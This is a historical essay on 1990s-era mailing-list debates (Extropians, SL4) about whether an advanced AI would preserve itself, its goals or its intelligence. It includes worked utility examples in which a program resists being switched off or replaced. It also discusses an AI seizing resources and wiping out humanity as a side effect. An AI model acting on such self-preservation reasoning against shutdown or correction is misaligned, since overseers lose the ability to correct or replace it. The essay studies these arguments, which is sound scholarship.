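# How arguments about AI self-preservation developed before the formal papers on instrumental convergence

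## What does it mean to say that an AI would preserve itself or its goals?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), self-preservation means acting to stay in existence or in operation. A program preserves itself if it copies itself to a second computer before its owners shut down the first, or if it persuades them not to shut it down. Since the mid-1990s, people have argued over whether an advanced AI would behave like this even if nobody had designed it to. The best-known answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some subgoals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. The papers usually cited for it are by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, from 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, from 2012.

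By then, people had been discussing the argument on mailing lists and blogs for a decade or more. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), wrote that one of those lists had hosted hundreds of discussions containing ideas that Bostrom and others later developed in public writings. But a sentence such as "the AI will want to survive" can mean several different things, and people writing e-mails do not always specify which one they mean.

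### Goals, subgoals and the off switch

A final goal, called a "supergoal" or "fundamental value" on the early lists, is what an agent wants for its own sake. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is what the agent wants only because it helps to achieve something else. The terms "auxiliary goal" and "intermediate goal" also appear in older posts. Here, a program "wants" an outcome if it picks its actions by how well they serve that outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

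A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent as seeking the highest expected number. The expected utility of an action *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *P(o | a)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and *U(o)* is the number attached to that outcome. The function need not appear anywhere in the program's code. It may be only an observer's summary of the choices the program makes.

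These terms distinguish three claims about survival. An AI might have a survival instinct, a disposition to avoid destruction without calculating what survival is for. Animals have such instincts because natural selection removed the ones that lacked them, but a machine would have to get the disposition from another source, such as a programmer who built it in. An AI might instead treat survival as a subgoal, because a machine that no longer runs can do little for its final goal. Or it might value survival for its own sake, as one of its final goals.

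Suppose a chess program that understands far more about the world than any real one is due to play a single match. Its utility function gives 1 if its side wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays, it has a 60% chance of winning, and if its operators switch it off beforehand, its side forfeits. Staying on therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 and being switched off has 0, so the program will avoid being switched off if it can, even though its utility function gives no value to survival itself. If the operators instead promise that a stronger program with a 90% chance of winning will take over the match, being switched off has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.6, and the program will prefer it. If the utility function also gives 0.5 for still being in operation after the match, survival becomes a final goal as well. Staying on then scores 1.1 against 0.9, so the program will resist replacement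 even though this lowers its side's chance of winning. A program with a bare instinct for survival would resist being switched off in all three cases.

So the three claims predict different behaviour, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. For example, the fact that computers did not evolve is a reason to doubt that an AI would have a survival instinct, but not that it would preserve itself as a subgoal. The subgoal argument applies only to an agent that can represent its own shutdown, do something about it, and foresee how it would hinder the agent's goal. An ordinary chess engine does not qualify, because it chooses among moves on a board and represents neither the switch nor itself.

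Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is different from self-preservation. It means acting to prevent changes to one's present final goals. If the operators leave the chess program running but change its goal to winning at draughts, nothing threatens its existence. But it will then pursue wins at draughts, and nobody will play the chess match. Under the utility function the program has before the change, that future is worth 0, the same as being off. Under the function it would have afterwards, the change looks fine. Whether an agent has reason to resist such a change depends on which of the two functions it would use to judge the operators' plan.

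An AI's goal can also survive even when it is unclear whether the program has. If the operators erase the program and install a copy with the same goal on a new machine, the goal survives, but whether the program does depends on what one counts as the program. Transhumanists already knew this puzzle well from debates about copying human minds.

This arithmetic is not a formal argument, which either proceeds from stated axioms or ends in a proved theorem. It shows only what one invented agent would do, not what agents in general would do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, but their proof does not involve survival. To conclude that a machine would resist being switched off, one needs further premises about what the machine knows, what it can do and what it is for.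 People on the lists supplied such premises in ordinary prose.

### Images from before the lists

The formal papers on instrumental convergence had precedents in fiction. Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround", requires a robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with protecting humans or obeying them. Survival here is a rule that the manufacturer installs and deliberately ranks last. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew after learning that two of them mean to disconnect it. HAL gives the importance of the mission as its reason, which makes survival a subgoal. But as the last astronaut pulls out its memory, HAL says that it is afraid, which sounds much more like instinct.

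Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The machine would not need to feel fear or malice to do this. The remark is hard to date because it is known mainly through a second-hand report in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. It concerns resources more than survival, but like the later argument, it describes a harmless final goal leading to an alarming subgoal.

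lukeprog's timeline includes two further precedents. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1970 that readiness to cut the power would not be enough to stop an "ultraintelligent machine" from taking over. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots so that nobody would switch it off. Good described in some detail how the machine could do this but more or less assumed that it would want to, adding only that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a self-spreading program comes to seek its own preservation and more resources, and fakes its own death to gain time. lukeprog calls these aims convergent instrumental subgoals, applying Bostrom's vocabulary 35 years after the novel appeared. The novel is good evidence that people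 could imagine this behaviour in 1977, but weaker evidence that anyone had argued it would hold for almost any goal.

### The lists and blogs

A small movement of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, met on the Extropians list. The Extropy Institute sponsored the list, and the institute's president, Max More, gave the founding year as 1991 in *Extropy Institute information* (1997). The same notice lists Minsky as keynote speaker at the institute's conference in June 1995. More (1996) recalled in a post to subscribers that Perry Metzger started the list and soon handed it over.

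According to Greg Burch (1998), one of the institute's directors, for some years only members of the institute and other paying subscribers could join the list, and most of them also knew one another outside it. Traffic varied. A statistics report from late May 1994, which Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list, counted 24 messages from 21 people. The list grew much larger after it opened to everyone. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 a day.

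The subscribers included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, at seventeen. A few of the regulars mattered much more than the rest, and an argument that none of the regulars took up could easily be forgotten. When members discussed charging for access in 1997, Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) answered that a list costs almost nothing to run and that people would be paying for "the time and attention of a few people", among whom he named More, Natasha Vita-More and Sandberg.

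AI was one of a dozen interests on the list. The welcome message, which the list's manager, David McFadzean (1996), reposted that October, puts it alongside life extension, nanotechnology, space colonisation and libertarian politics. The message also warns newcomers against debating basics. On past experience, anyone who argued for dying a natural death at sixty would be refuted and then met with silence. Nearly everyone on the list took the value of their own survival as settled, and they could easily have carried that assumption over to machines when they discussed whether a machine would want to go on existing.

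Yudkowsky soon wanted a narrower forum. The first was a closed "Singularitarian" list in March 1999. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, ruled out futuristic debate in favour of practical efforts to bring about the Singularity, the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than human. SL4 followed, and Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find a future technology. One early member recalls in *my recollection of how this all got started* that the big subject there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

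SL4 was a moderated list. Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and it preferred advanced questions to "rehashing the basics". Some subscribers were trying to build the kind of AI the list discussed. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002) used it to recruit for Novamente, a project he hoped would yield a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and improve its own code. In 2004 Goertzel started the AGI list, which gave people building such systems their own venue, and a companion list on the Singularity.

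The argument then moved to blogs. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and an early list of contributors includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Finney and Sandberg. LessWrong opened in February 2009, starting with Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias. By the spring of 2011 it was about a thousand times as active as SL4. Largely the same people took part in these forums. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows Dai on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009, so someone writing a later post may well be building on an exchange they joined years earlier on another forum, without mentioning it.

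### What survives of the record

The largest gap in the record is at the beginning. In April 1993 the Extropians list's administrator, Harry Shapiro (1993), signed messages with the words "Private Communication for the Extropian Community since 1991", and subscribers took that privacy seriously. When a newcomer asked for the old archive, Tim Freeman (1996) explained that nobody could forward a post without its author's permission, so "anything of value that happened on that list is essentially lost". The next day More confirmed that one reason for the rule was to let people speak without their employers hearing of it.

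The date when the privacy ended has caused some confusion. lukeprog put it at 1998, until Dai noticed that the public archive held posts from 1996 and 1997, and lukeprog conceded the year was probably wrong. The posts of the time point to the summer of 1996. McFadzean announced a public web archive on 25 July, More wrote on 3 August that the list "has always been private, but now it's not", and the October welcome message told subscribers to expect publication. (Burch's history has the subscription fee ending about a year earlier, so the list may have opened in two steps.)

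The early years of the Extropians' mailing list may not be lost. In June 1999 another subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, told Yudkowsky that nobody had archived them, and Yudkowsky (1999) compared the news to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied the same day that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of others did too. But publishing the messages would require the consent of everyone who wrote them, which lukeprog in 2012 thought nearly impossible to get. The unpublished years include 1993, when Vernor Vinge's essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" argued that people could not keep a superintelligent machine confined. The Extropians very likely discussed it.

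For this reason, "earliest" can only mean the earliest post or argument that anyone has found. The public archives also have smaller faults, including a gap of about a year and a half between the old Extropians archive and that of its successor list. Dates can be wrong too. The index page *Extropians By Subject* for August 2000 covers 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were off. A date therefore needs checking against the replies and quotations around it.

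Memory does not reliably fill the gaps. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reviews an online meeting in January 2026 at which More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated AI again. They discussed the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that destroys humanity because its only goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom made the idea famous, but Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that they might have thought of it.

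## How did the argument arise that survival serves almost any goal?

The subgoal argument appears in the Extropians list's public archive about five weeks after McFadzean announced the archive, though the subgoal was intelligence, not survival. In late August 1996, subscribers were discussing what a superintelligence ("SI" on the list) would want from people. One of them asked what an AI could need, since it has no use for food, clothing or shelter. Dan Clemmensen answered on 30 August that the only kind of SI that really matters is one that wants to become more intelligent, because each improvement helps it make the next. He thought the first SI would have this motivation "almost by definition", because its creators would surely have it too, or they would not be building an SI.

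The claim so far is about a final goal and depends on what the creators happen to want. The next day Clemmensen made an argument that didn't depend on this. A more intelligent SI would achieve most other goals more readily, so greater intelligence is likely to be "an intermediate goal for any of the other goals". This moves from most goals to any goal, qualified only by the word "likely". Clemmensen applied the same reasoning to people. If they wanted nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) or uploading (the transfer of a human mind to a computer), the fastest way was probably to develop an SI first and let it do the work. Clemmensen expected this to bring the Singularity within ten years.

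In the message of 30 August, humanity dies as a side effect of the SI's decision to compute faster. The SI gathers all the mass in the solar system, most of it from the Sun, and turns it into computing units, because it does not think humanity worth considering. A few days later Bostrom, writing from a London School of Economics address, suggested that a single malicious AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Clemmensen replied on 3 September that it would take weeks and would not require malice, since an AI was "likely to destroy humanity as a side effect" unless preserving humanity was one of its active goals.

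This is already much of what Bostrom would later call instrumental convergence, but it leaves out survival. Nobody in the exchange asks whether Clemmensen's SI, which takes the Sun apart, would stop people from switching it off, though the same reasoning easily extends to that question.

### Would a superintelligence do better by cooperating?

Eric Watt Forste agreed that the SI to worry about was one that wanted more intelligence, but he argued that it would solve problems better by cooperating with human researchers than by eating them. In a message that Clemmensen quoted on 31 August, he wrote that the human species holds a great deal of computing power, and he compared using it to looking things up on the Web before trying to work them out from scratch.

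Forste gave a fuller version on 3 September, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek had argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows about local circumstances, and that no central planner can collect it. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone gathering it. Forste argued that an SI would face the planner's problem. It would also need sensors and limbs, because by itself it can only compute, and five billion humans already had both. Building a replacement for them would delay its work on whatever goal it had.

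A second message that evening was about an SI that wanted to destroy civilisation. In *Thinking about the future*, Forste (1996) did not doubt that it could succeed, but argued that in a mind with many projects, this one would interfere with most of the others. Those projects would benefit from human cooperation, so they would weaken the urge to destroy. Most people's taste for violence gives way to their interest in sex, money and influence for much the same reason. Forste admitted to perhaps "being an ostrich about this" and asked for solid counterarguments.

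Clemmensen sent two messages the next day, ten minutes apart. One argued that people would be useful only for a short time, because employing them means contracts and management, and an SI could soon build something more efficient. In Clemmensen's plan, the SI would get control of a large sum of money, solve the remaining engineering problems of nanotechnology, send purchase orders to machine-tool manufacturers and hire humans to build the first assemblers. The machines would then copy themselves, and within weeks the SI would have more sensors and limbs than all of humanity. The other message addressed the point about competing projects. Clemmensen could think of many goals that a maximal increase in computing capacity would serve best, and an SI with any of them might convert all available resources, "wiping out humanity as a trivial side effect". Forste had explained why an SI would probably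 not set out to destroy civilisation, but the SI in this message could wipe out humanity without setting out to.

Forste's best point is stronger than Clemmensen allowed. Hayek's argument is about where knowledge is, so a more intelligent planner does not by itself answer it. A superintelligence would also need its own sensors nearly everywhere, and Clemmensen's estimate that building them would take a few weeks is a guess. But even if Forste was right about the costs, people would be safe only while they remained the cheapest source of knowledge and labour. Clemmensen saw this, disliked it, and hoped that a superintelligence would discover "a compelling reason to be nice to humanity", but could not offer one based on usefulness.

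The same dispute resumed three years later with different people. In the summer of 1999, More wrote that even "superpowerful and ultraintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange". A subscriber who signed as den Otter had already argued in August 1998 that businessmen need customers and dictators need their people, but someone with godlike powers would have no rational reason to share them. On 1 August 1999, den Otter argued that peers are worth 0 to a superintelligence that can expand its own mind, because it has no use for them, and that their value drops to −1 because they also use up resources and may have goals that conflict with its own. Den Otter called cooperation "for the weak and limited". Yudkowsky, who disagreed with den Otter about almost everything else, had "no argument" with the claim that a superintelligence could do without peers.

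### The objection that an AI wants nothing by itself

On the opposing view, an AI would have no wants. In November 1996 Yudkowsky was already asking why a "Power", list slang for a superintelligence, would keep "an archaic, destructive, and unpleasant imperative like survival". He argued that evolution had put this drive into people, that a Power would erase anything of the sort, and that nobody would be strong enough to threaten one. The subscriber arguing the other side had said that all human subgoals contribute to the big one, survival. Both treated survival only as a built-in drive, and neither considered that it might be a subgoal of something else.

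The clearest statement of the objection came in September 1998, in a thread about what "prime directive" an AI should have. Michael Lorrey proposed a single rule, that the AI should always choose whatever best served its long-term rational self-interest. He expected such an AI to treat others well, on the libertarian theory that harming people works against one's own interests in the long run. Yudkowsky wanted no fixed rules. When Lorrey insisted that an AI must have at least one primary goal, Yudkowsky answered that the programmer did not have to force that goal on the AI.

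Rob Harris thought the whole discussion rested on the mistake of taking human minds as the model for any intelligence and then worrying about how to restrain the result. In the message that Yudkowsky quoted on 15 September, Harris says that an AI nobody has programmed "to want or need anything" will do nothing spontaneously, so programmers need only refrain from telling it to take over the world. He added that consciousness is merely awareness and does not bring a self-preservation instinct.

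Yudkowsky emphatically agreed, arguing that the desires to dominate and rebel are products of a long evolution and that "if you don't program an emotion into an AI, it simply isn't there". Yudkowsky then described what he called a minor consequence. In his view, every choice in a properly designed AI requires a goal, so an AI without one does nothing "internally or externally", which means it does not even think. It therefore needs at least one goal from the start, although Yudkowsky wanted this to be a goal that the AI could have arrived at by itself and could later reconsider.

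An AI that wants nothing is safe but useless, and anyone who builds an AI to do something will give it a goal. Clemmensen's 1996 argument then applies to it. Harris had a good case against a survival instinct, and Eric Drexler makes a related one for today's systems in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), where he contrasts the selection of parameters in machine learning with the selection of whole organisms that had to survive. But even without a survival instinct, an AI can have survival as a subgoal, which needs no separate programming. Neither Harris nor Yudkowsky mentioned this at the time. Harris forwarded Yudkowsky's message to the list about an hour later with the comment "wahey! I'm on a roll".

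Clemmensen made the connection three months later, again for intelligence. A subscriber called Samael had argued that an AI would have no reason to change its overriding goal, and had asked why an AI programmed to value painting things red would care about being intelligent. Samael thought an AI would value intelligence, like any other trait, only as much as its programmers had told it to. Clemmensen (1998) replied on 15 December that the AI presumably knows it uses logic, reasoning and creativity to achieve its goal, so getting more of them is "an obvious subgoal to just about any other goal".

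This version improves on the 1996 one in two ways. The phrase "just about any" limits the claim to what the premise supports, and Clemmensen now specifies that the AI has to know that its own intelligence is what gets things painted. Clemmensen also had a fallback that did not depend on the subgoal argument, which was that some researcher might simply make "increase your intelligence" the overriding goal.

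### Den Otter's argument for survival

Den Otter came to the subject while arguing with Yudkowsky about what transhumanists should build. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI as soon as possible, expecting nanotechnology weapons to destroy the world otherwise. Den Otter thought this suicidal and wanted to hold AI back until a group of people, preferably including den Otter, could upload themselves simultaneously. Yudkowsky claimed not to care about surviving, or about humanity surviving, so long as somebody found out what was right and did it. As a result, the "agent" in their argument is sometimes an AI and sometimes Yudkowsky, and a point about one often turns into a point about the other.

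In February 1999 den Otter wrote that survival was "the prerequisite for _all_ other actions", and that any philosophy which did not value personal survival above everything else was irrational by definition. Yudkowsky answered that, by this standard, Newton should have given up physics for alchemy or theology, which people then thought more likely to lead to immortality, and Gilgamesh, who sought eternal life, would have behaved more ethically than Socrates. In March den Otter argued more modestly that even someone who does not know whether morality is objective does well to stay alive, because it "buys you time" to consider the question.

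By the end of July, den Otter and Yudkowsky were arguing about what a superintelligence would do. Den Otter expected it to seek total control. Yudkowsky replied on 28 July that acting to increase one's own power makes no rational sense "except in terms of a greater goal". On 1 August, den Otter answered that the greater goal was survival, "the basic prerequisite for everything else", but conceded in parentheses that survival was strictly speaking an auxiliary goal, "but one that must always be included".

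Yudkowsky replied five and a half hours later. He wrote the claim as a formula, "For all goals G: Survival is a subgoal of G," and then gave a counterexample. Someone whose goal is to maximise the sum of human pleasure might do best to die in a raid on the headquarters of the Luddites who stand in the way. The raider's death would take some pleasure from the total, but the raid may add much more.

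Den Otter had therefore shown at most that survival is a subgoal of most goals. According to Yudkowsky, den Otter then treated it as a subgoal of all goals, then as an end in itself, then as the only possible end in itself, and finally called everything else irrational. "I think you're skipping a few steps here", Yudkowsky remarked. Even a subgoal of every goal would still be only a means, just as everyone needs oxygen to do anything but hardly anyone wants it for its own sake. And even if survival were an end in itself, it would not follow that it is the only one, since an agent may have several final goals.

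This was fair to den Otter's February message, which says that it is irrational to put anything above survival, but less fair to the message of 1 August, in which den Otter calls survival auxiliary and names the search for the highest possible pleasure as the most sensible final goal. Yudkowsky was delighted by the word "auxiliary" ("YES! *Think* about that!"), because an auxiliary goal has to serve another goal, and den Otter had still not shown that this other goal must involve den Otter.

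The word "prerequisite" is also too strong. An agent must survive to take any later action, but its goal may not require one. Other people may achieve the goal, or the agent may already have done enough to bring it about. Survival is a subgoal only to the extent that the goal still depends on what the agent does later.

### What survival is worth when someone else shares the goal

One can put this dependence into numbers. For an agent that cares only whether it achieves a goal *G*, the value of staying on is

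$$V_G = P(G \mid \text{on}) - P(G \mid \text{off})$$

where the two terms are the chances of *G* if the agent keeps running and if it shuts down. Survival is a subgoal of *G* when this difference is positive. Den Otter's claim was that it is positive for every *G*, and Yudkowsky's that it is positive for most.

Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of reaching its goal if it stays on and a 0.4 chance if it shuts down, because the goal might come about anyway. Survival then raises its chance of success by 0.5, which is a good reason to avoid shutdown, but not in every case. If the only way to stay on would cut the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, below the 0.4 it would have if shut down, the agent should let itself be switched off. If, as with the chess program, a stronger successor with the same goal is ready to take over and has a 0.95 chance, the agent's survival lowers the chance of success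 by 0.05.

Yudkowsky described a hypothetical case of this kind, with himself as the agent. In it, the AIs he created exterminate him because they no longer need him to serve the goals they all share. The value of his surviving "has been reduced to zero", since "the causal link between survival and accomplishment has been broken". He would not live to see the result, but his goal was "not 'seeing X' but simply 'X'".

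The general version of the point is in something like computer code. Den Otter's subgoal was increase(power(me)). Yudkowsky thought that this assumed more than necessary and that a rational agent needs only

increase(power(entity e: e.goal == me.goal))

In words, the agent should increase the power of any entity that has the same goal as its own. The agent may well be such an entity, and often it will be the only one around, in which case the two lines of code lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions when there is another such entity. Den Otter calculated that peers are worth −1 to a superintelligence by assuming that their goals might conflict with its own. A peer with the same goal is an asset, and if it is more capable than the agent, it has a better claim to the available resources.

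This does not refute the subgoal argument, and Yudkowsky did not think it did. If he shared the goals of the Powers, "the same inexorable reasoning" would make their survival a subgoal of his. In another message that evening, he proposed to create an SI and "protect it from interference" as a subgoal of serving whatever turned out to be right. So an AI that reasons like this may accept its own replacement and still resist people who want to shut it down without replacing it. It would also have reason to resist a replacement with a different goal.

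Much depends on how sure the agent is that its successor has the same goal. Let that probability be *q*, and suppose that a successor with a different goal leaves the chance of success at 0.4, the same as with no successor. Shutting down then gives a chance of 0.95*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.9 only if *q* is above about 0.91. An agent with ordinary doubts about its operators' work might therefore keep running even though a trustworthy successor would do better. Yudkowsky replied to such doubts that "you don't know what *you'll* do tomorrow, either". If the agent gives itself only a 90% chance of keeping its present goal, and losing it would also leave the chance of success at 0.4, the threshold for handing over falls to about 0.82.

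Den Otter's answer on 5 August took a "different approach". Den Otter wrote that people pursue goals because success gives them pleasure, so everyone is really after pleasure, and the way to get the most of it is to stay alive as long as possible. On this view, someone who builds an AI that kills them has given up a potential infinity of pleasure for "a brief moment of satisfaction". This argument starts from a particular final goal, one's own pleasure, so it is no longer an argument that survival serves any goal. Nobody else can achieve that goal on one's behalf, so no successor is good enough, and survival is valuable whenever more pleasure than pain lies ahead.

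The disagreement came down to whether final goals must refer to the agent that has them. Yudkowsky had invoked Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are preferable, because "X" is simpler than "I see X". Den Otter replied that goals are mental states and so depend on the observer by definition. Neither argument works. A goal's simplicity does not show that a given agent has it. And although every goal belongs to someone, it need not be about that person. For example, a parent who wants a child to be happy after the parent's death has a mental state that concerns only the child.

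Den Otter's message also returned to the idea from March. Being alive leaves a nearly infinite number of goals to choose from, and "being dead gives you exactly zero choice". Survival is therefore a safe bet for anyone who has not yet found out what is worth wanting. This is den Otter's best argument, because it applies even to an agent that is unsure of its final goal. But Yudkowsky's exception covers it too. He had written on 1 August that he did not know what was right and wanted to make sure that someone found out, "not necessarily me". If another mind is more likely to find the answer and act on it, an uncertain agent can leave the matter to that mind. It needs to stay alive only if it insists on finding out for itself or cannot trust anyone else to act on the answer.

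A programmer can partly decide whether a machine's goal refers to the machine itself. Yudkowsky had asked den Otter how one would program selfishness into an AI, and den Otter had answered, "Make survival the Prime Directive." An AI with that goal would resist even a perfect successor. Yudkowsky objected that goals that programmers install at the start are "both unnecessary and unstable". Den Otter replied, "Could be", but said the question had been how to program selfishness, not how to make the most stable system.

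## Would an AI keep the goals it was given?

In August 1999, Yudkowsky told den Otter that installed goals were unstable, a position he had been defending against Bostrom since the previous December. The subgoal argument depends on a fixed final goal, because the subgoals are whatever would serve that goal. If a sufficiently intelligent AI drops whatever goal its programmers gave it, nobody can say much about its subgoals, and giving it a harmless goal offers no protection.

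Doubts that an AI would keep its goals appear in the first weeks of the public archive. On 25 August 1996 Peter Voss wrote that people needed breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarted them, so that they could build an AI that shared their purposes. He expected it to have some sort of pain and pleasure motivator and preassigned goals. Sandberg replied the next day that it is very hard to give an AI preassigned goals, because one that is flexible enough, or that evolves, will probably change them. He thought evolving systems might still move towards evolutionarily stable goals, if any exist. He also liked Voss's suggestion to develop AI first as an extension of human minds, because people would then enter the posthuman world as an old but important subsystem, like the brainstem.

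In September 1996 Bostrom listed two possibilities without taking a side. The values of whichever group built the first superhuman AI might well end up in all the later ones, or sufficiently intelligent minds might converge on the same values because those values are in some sense objective. A message of January 1997, *Superintelligences' motivation*, probably also by Bostrom judging by its vocabulary, is closer to his later view. It discusses an "autopotent" system, one with full control over its own workings. If such a system is motivated by pleasure and pain, it can give itself pleasure. But if its goal is to solve some problem in the outside world, it has no reason to give itself pleasure or a false belief that it has succeeded, since it would know that neither would solve the problem.

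### Painting things red

Clemmensen had been arguing that no scheme for containing AIs would work if even one researcher let an AI reprogram itself. Samael replied in December 1998 that one must have a reason to do something before doing it. An agent with an overarching goal has reason to modify its subgoals whenever this brings the goal closer, but no reason to modify the overarching goal. Samael's example was an AI programmed with the motive "painting things red is good", which would go on painting things red.

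This argument works because the AI's reasons have to come from something it wants. To find fault with red paint, it would need a standard by which red things might not be worth having, and its programmers gave it no such standard. But the argument covers only changes that the AI makes deliberately, and not quite all of those. If a rich neighbour offered to have the whole town painted red on the condition that the AI stop wanting red things, the AI's goal would give it a reason to accept.

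Samael also allowed that an AI which considered what its goal meant, and why it had that goal, might well conclude that painting things red was no better than increasing its own intelligence. But Samael saw no reason for the AI to start considering this. If Clemmensen's answer was right, though, the AI would make itself more intelligent to help it paint things red, and it might then start to question its goal. Clemmensen added that some researcher might build goal modification into the design, a possibility that no argument about the AI's reasons can rule out.

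### The interim goal system

Yudkowsky was counting on that kind of reflection. In September 1998 he announced in *SITE* a long web essay called "Coding a Transhuman AI", which was then about half finished. Its contents list includes "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". An interim goal system is a design in which an AI starts with no fixed goals and reasons its way to them. The Prime Directive, as first worded, forbade programmers from ever letting arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the AI.

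The novelist Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied on 12 September that the rule might not be achievable but nobody should deliberately break it. He offered a new version, which said that programmers should use no coercions or lies, check the goal reasoning three times, make sure the AI knows it is fallible, and otherwise let it make up its own mind. A "coercion" was a goal that programmers imposed and that the AI could not have reached on its own. Lorrey's rule of rational self-interest was one, and Yudkowsky told him two days later that it would drive the AI insane. The same goal might arise as an interim goal, but then it would be a rule of thumb and never absolute.

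Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral, so he wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives that put great value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" on 6 December. He argued that a programmer who tells an AI to value human survival has to define "human", and that an overly rigid definition might keep people alive for unimaginable lengths of time while forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom. Two built-in values might also conflict, and the AI might try to remove the source of the conflict. He worried most about where such a system would end up after improving itself many times. Initial errors would either cancel out or build up, and he saw hope of their cancelling out only if the AI looked for correct answers instead of defending a particular set. He gave built-in coercions about a 1% chance of getting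 people into "paradise" when the alternative was extermination.

Bostrom answered the next day that a superintelligence would be able to work out what people meant by their moral terms and how they intended to apply them. Its makers therefore had to define a moral system and give the AI a strong desire to live by it. They could add safeguards, such as a clause letting people overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He conceded that getting it wrong might be fatal, but he did not think of this as coercion. "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police," he wrote on 8 December to John Clark, who had argued that nobody can hardwire a mind vastly more intelligent than their own. Bostrom said the trick was to select values such that the AI would not want to hurt anyone.

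### A goal from a blank slate

The exchange resumed on 23 February 1999, over a proposed addition to a list of frequently asked questions about transhumanism. The idea was to program posthumans, beings with far more than human abilities, to follow a moral code. Billy Brown objected that this was mind control and would not work for ever on minds that could modify themselves. Bostrom replied that a being with a certain fundamental value by definition "doesn't want to change it". He argued that it would not try to get round its programming, just as Brown was not trying to abolish his own survival instinct after learning that it came from evolution.

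Yudkowsky replied that he *was* trying to abolish his survival instinct, because an instinct that had evolved for other reasons was unlikely to match the right thing to do. He also said that posthumans would find their own goals whatever goals they started with. He called this "a specific formal result" and set out the derivation when Bostrom expressed astonishment.

In the version that Yudkowsky posted on 24 February, the AI begins with no goals and considers two possibilities. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero (call this *P*), or every goal has a value of zero. The AI does not know the probability of *P*, which one can write as *p*. If every goal is worth zero, all choices are equally good, so this possibility adds nothing to the score of any action. The expected value of an action *a* is therefore

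$$EV(a) = p \cdot V(a \mid P) + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p \cdot V(a \mid P)$$

where *V(a | P)* is what the action is worth if *P* is true. Every action's score contains the same factor *p*, so the factor makes no difference when the AI compares two actions, however small it is, as long as it is not zero. The AI can act as if some goal *G* has value. Yudkowsky stressed that it need not assume this.

So far *G* is only a name, and the AI needs some knowledge to get from it to a choice. Yudkowsky argued that almost any general AI would have enough. It would form rules of thumb that apply to every kind of goal, such as that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. Applying this rule to *G* gives "think about *G*", a goal derived from no goals at all. He admitted that this case was trivial, but he thought the same process would also work on goals that programmers had installed. If an AI starts with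 the goal of making humans happy and knows that its programmers put the goal there, it will form its own estimate of how much human happiness matters. That estimate will almost certainly differ a little from the one in its code, so the AI will have two versions of the same goal with different priorities. Yudkowsky feared that even this small conflict might drive it insane.

The cancelling step is valid. It resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as if God exists because one loses little if he does not. It shows that the AI can ignore the possibility that nothing matters, but not which goal has value, and not even whether that value is positive. Yudkowsky's notation says only that the value is not zero. Suppose that, if *P* is true, a search for *G* has a probability *q* of leading to a good worth 1 and otherwise leads to a harm worth −1. The expected value of searching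 is then

$$p\,[\,q - (1-q)\,] = p\,(2q-1)$$

which is zero when *q* is 0.5 and negative when *q* is lower. The derivation disposes of *p* and leaves *q* exactly where it was.

Bostrom made this objection in words the next day. He said the argument gives no reason to act unless one already has some probabilistic knowledge of objective values. As far as someone without that knowledge can tell, it might be horribly bad for anybody to look for them.

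Yudkowsky did think people had some such knowledge. He had written on 23 February that joy is more likely to be good than pain, and that higher intelligence is more likely to lead to the best future. Both claims are plausible, but an AI that began as a blank slate would have to learn them from somewhere. If the programmers put them into its knowledge base, they would be giving it goals indirectly. Yudkowsky didn't mind this. He told Bostrom he would be "a lot happier" if Bostrom got the interim goals he wanted by shaping the AI's knowledge.

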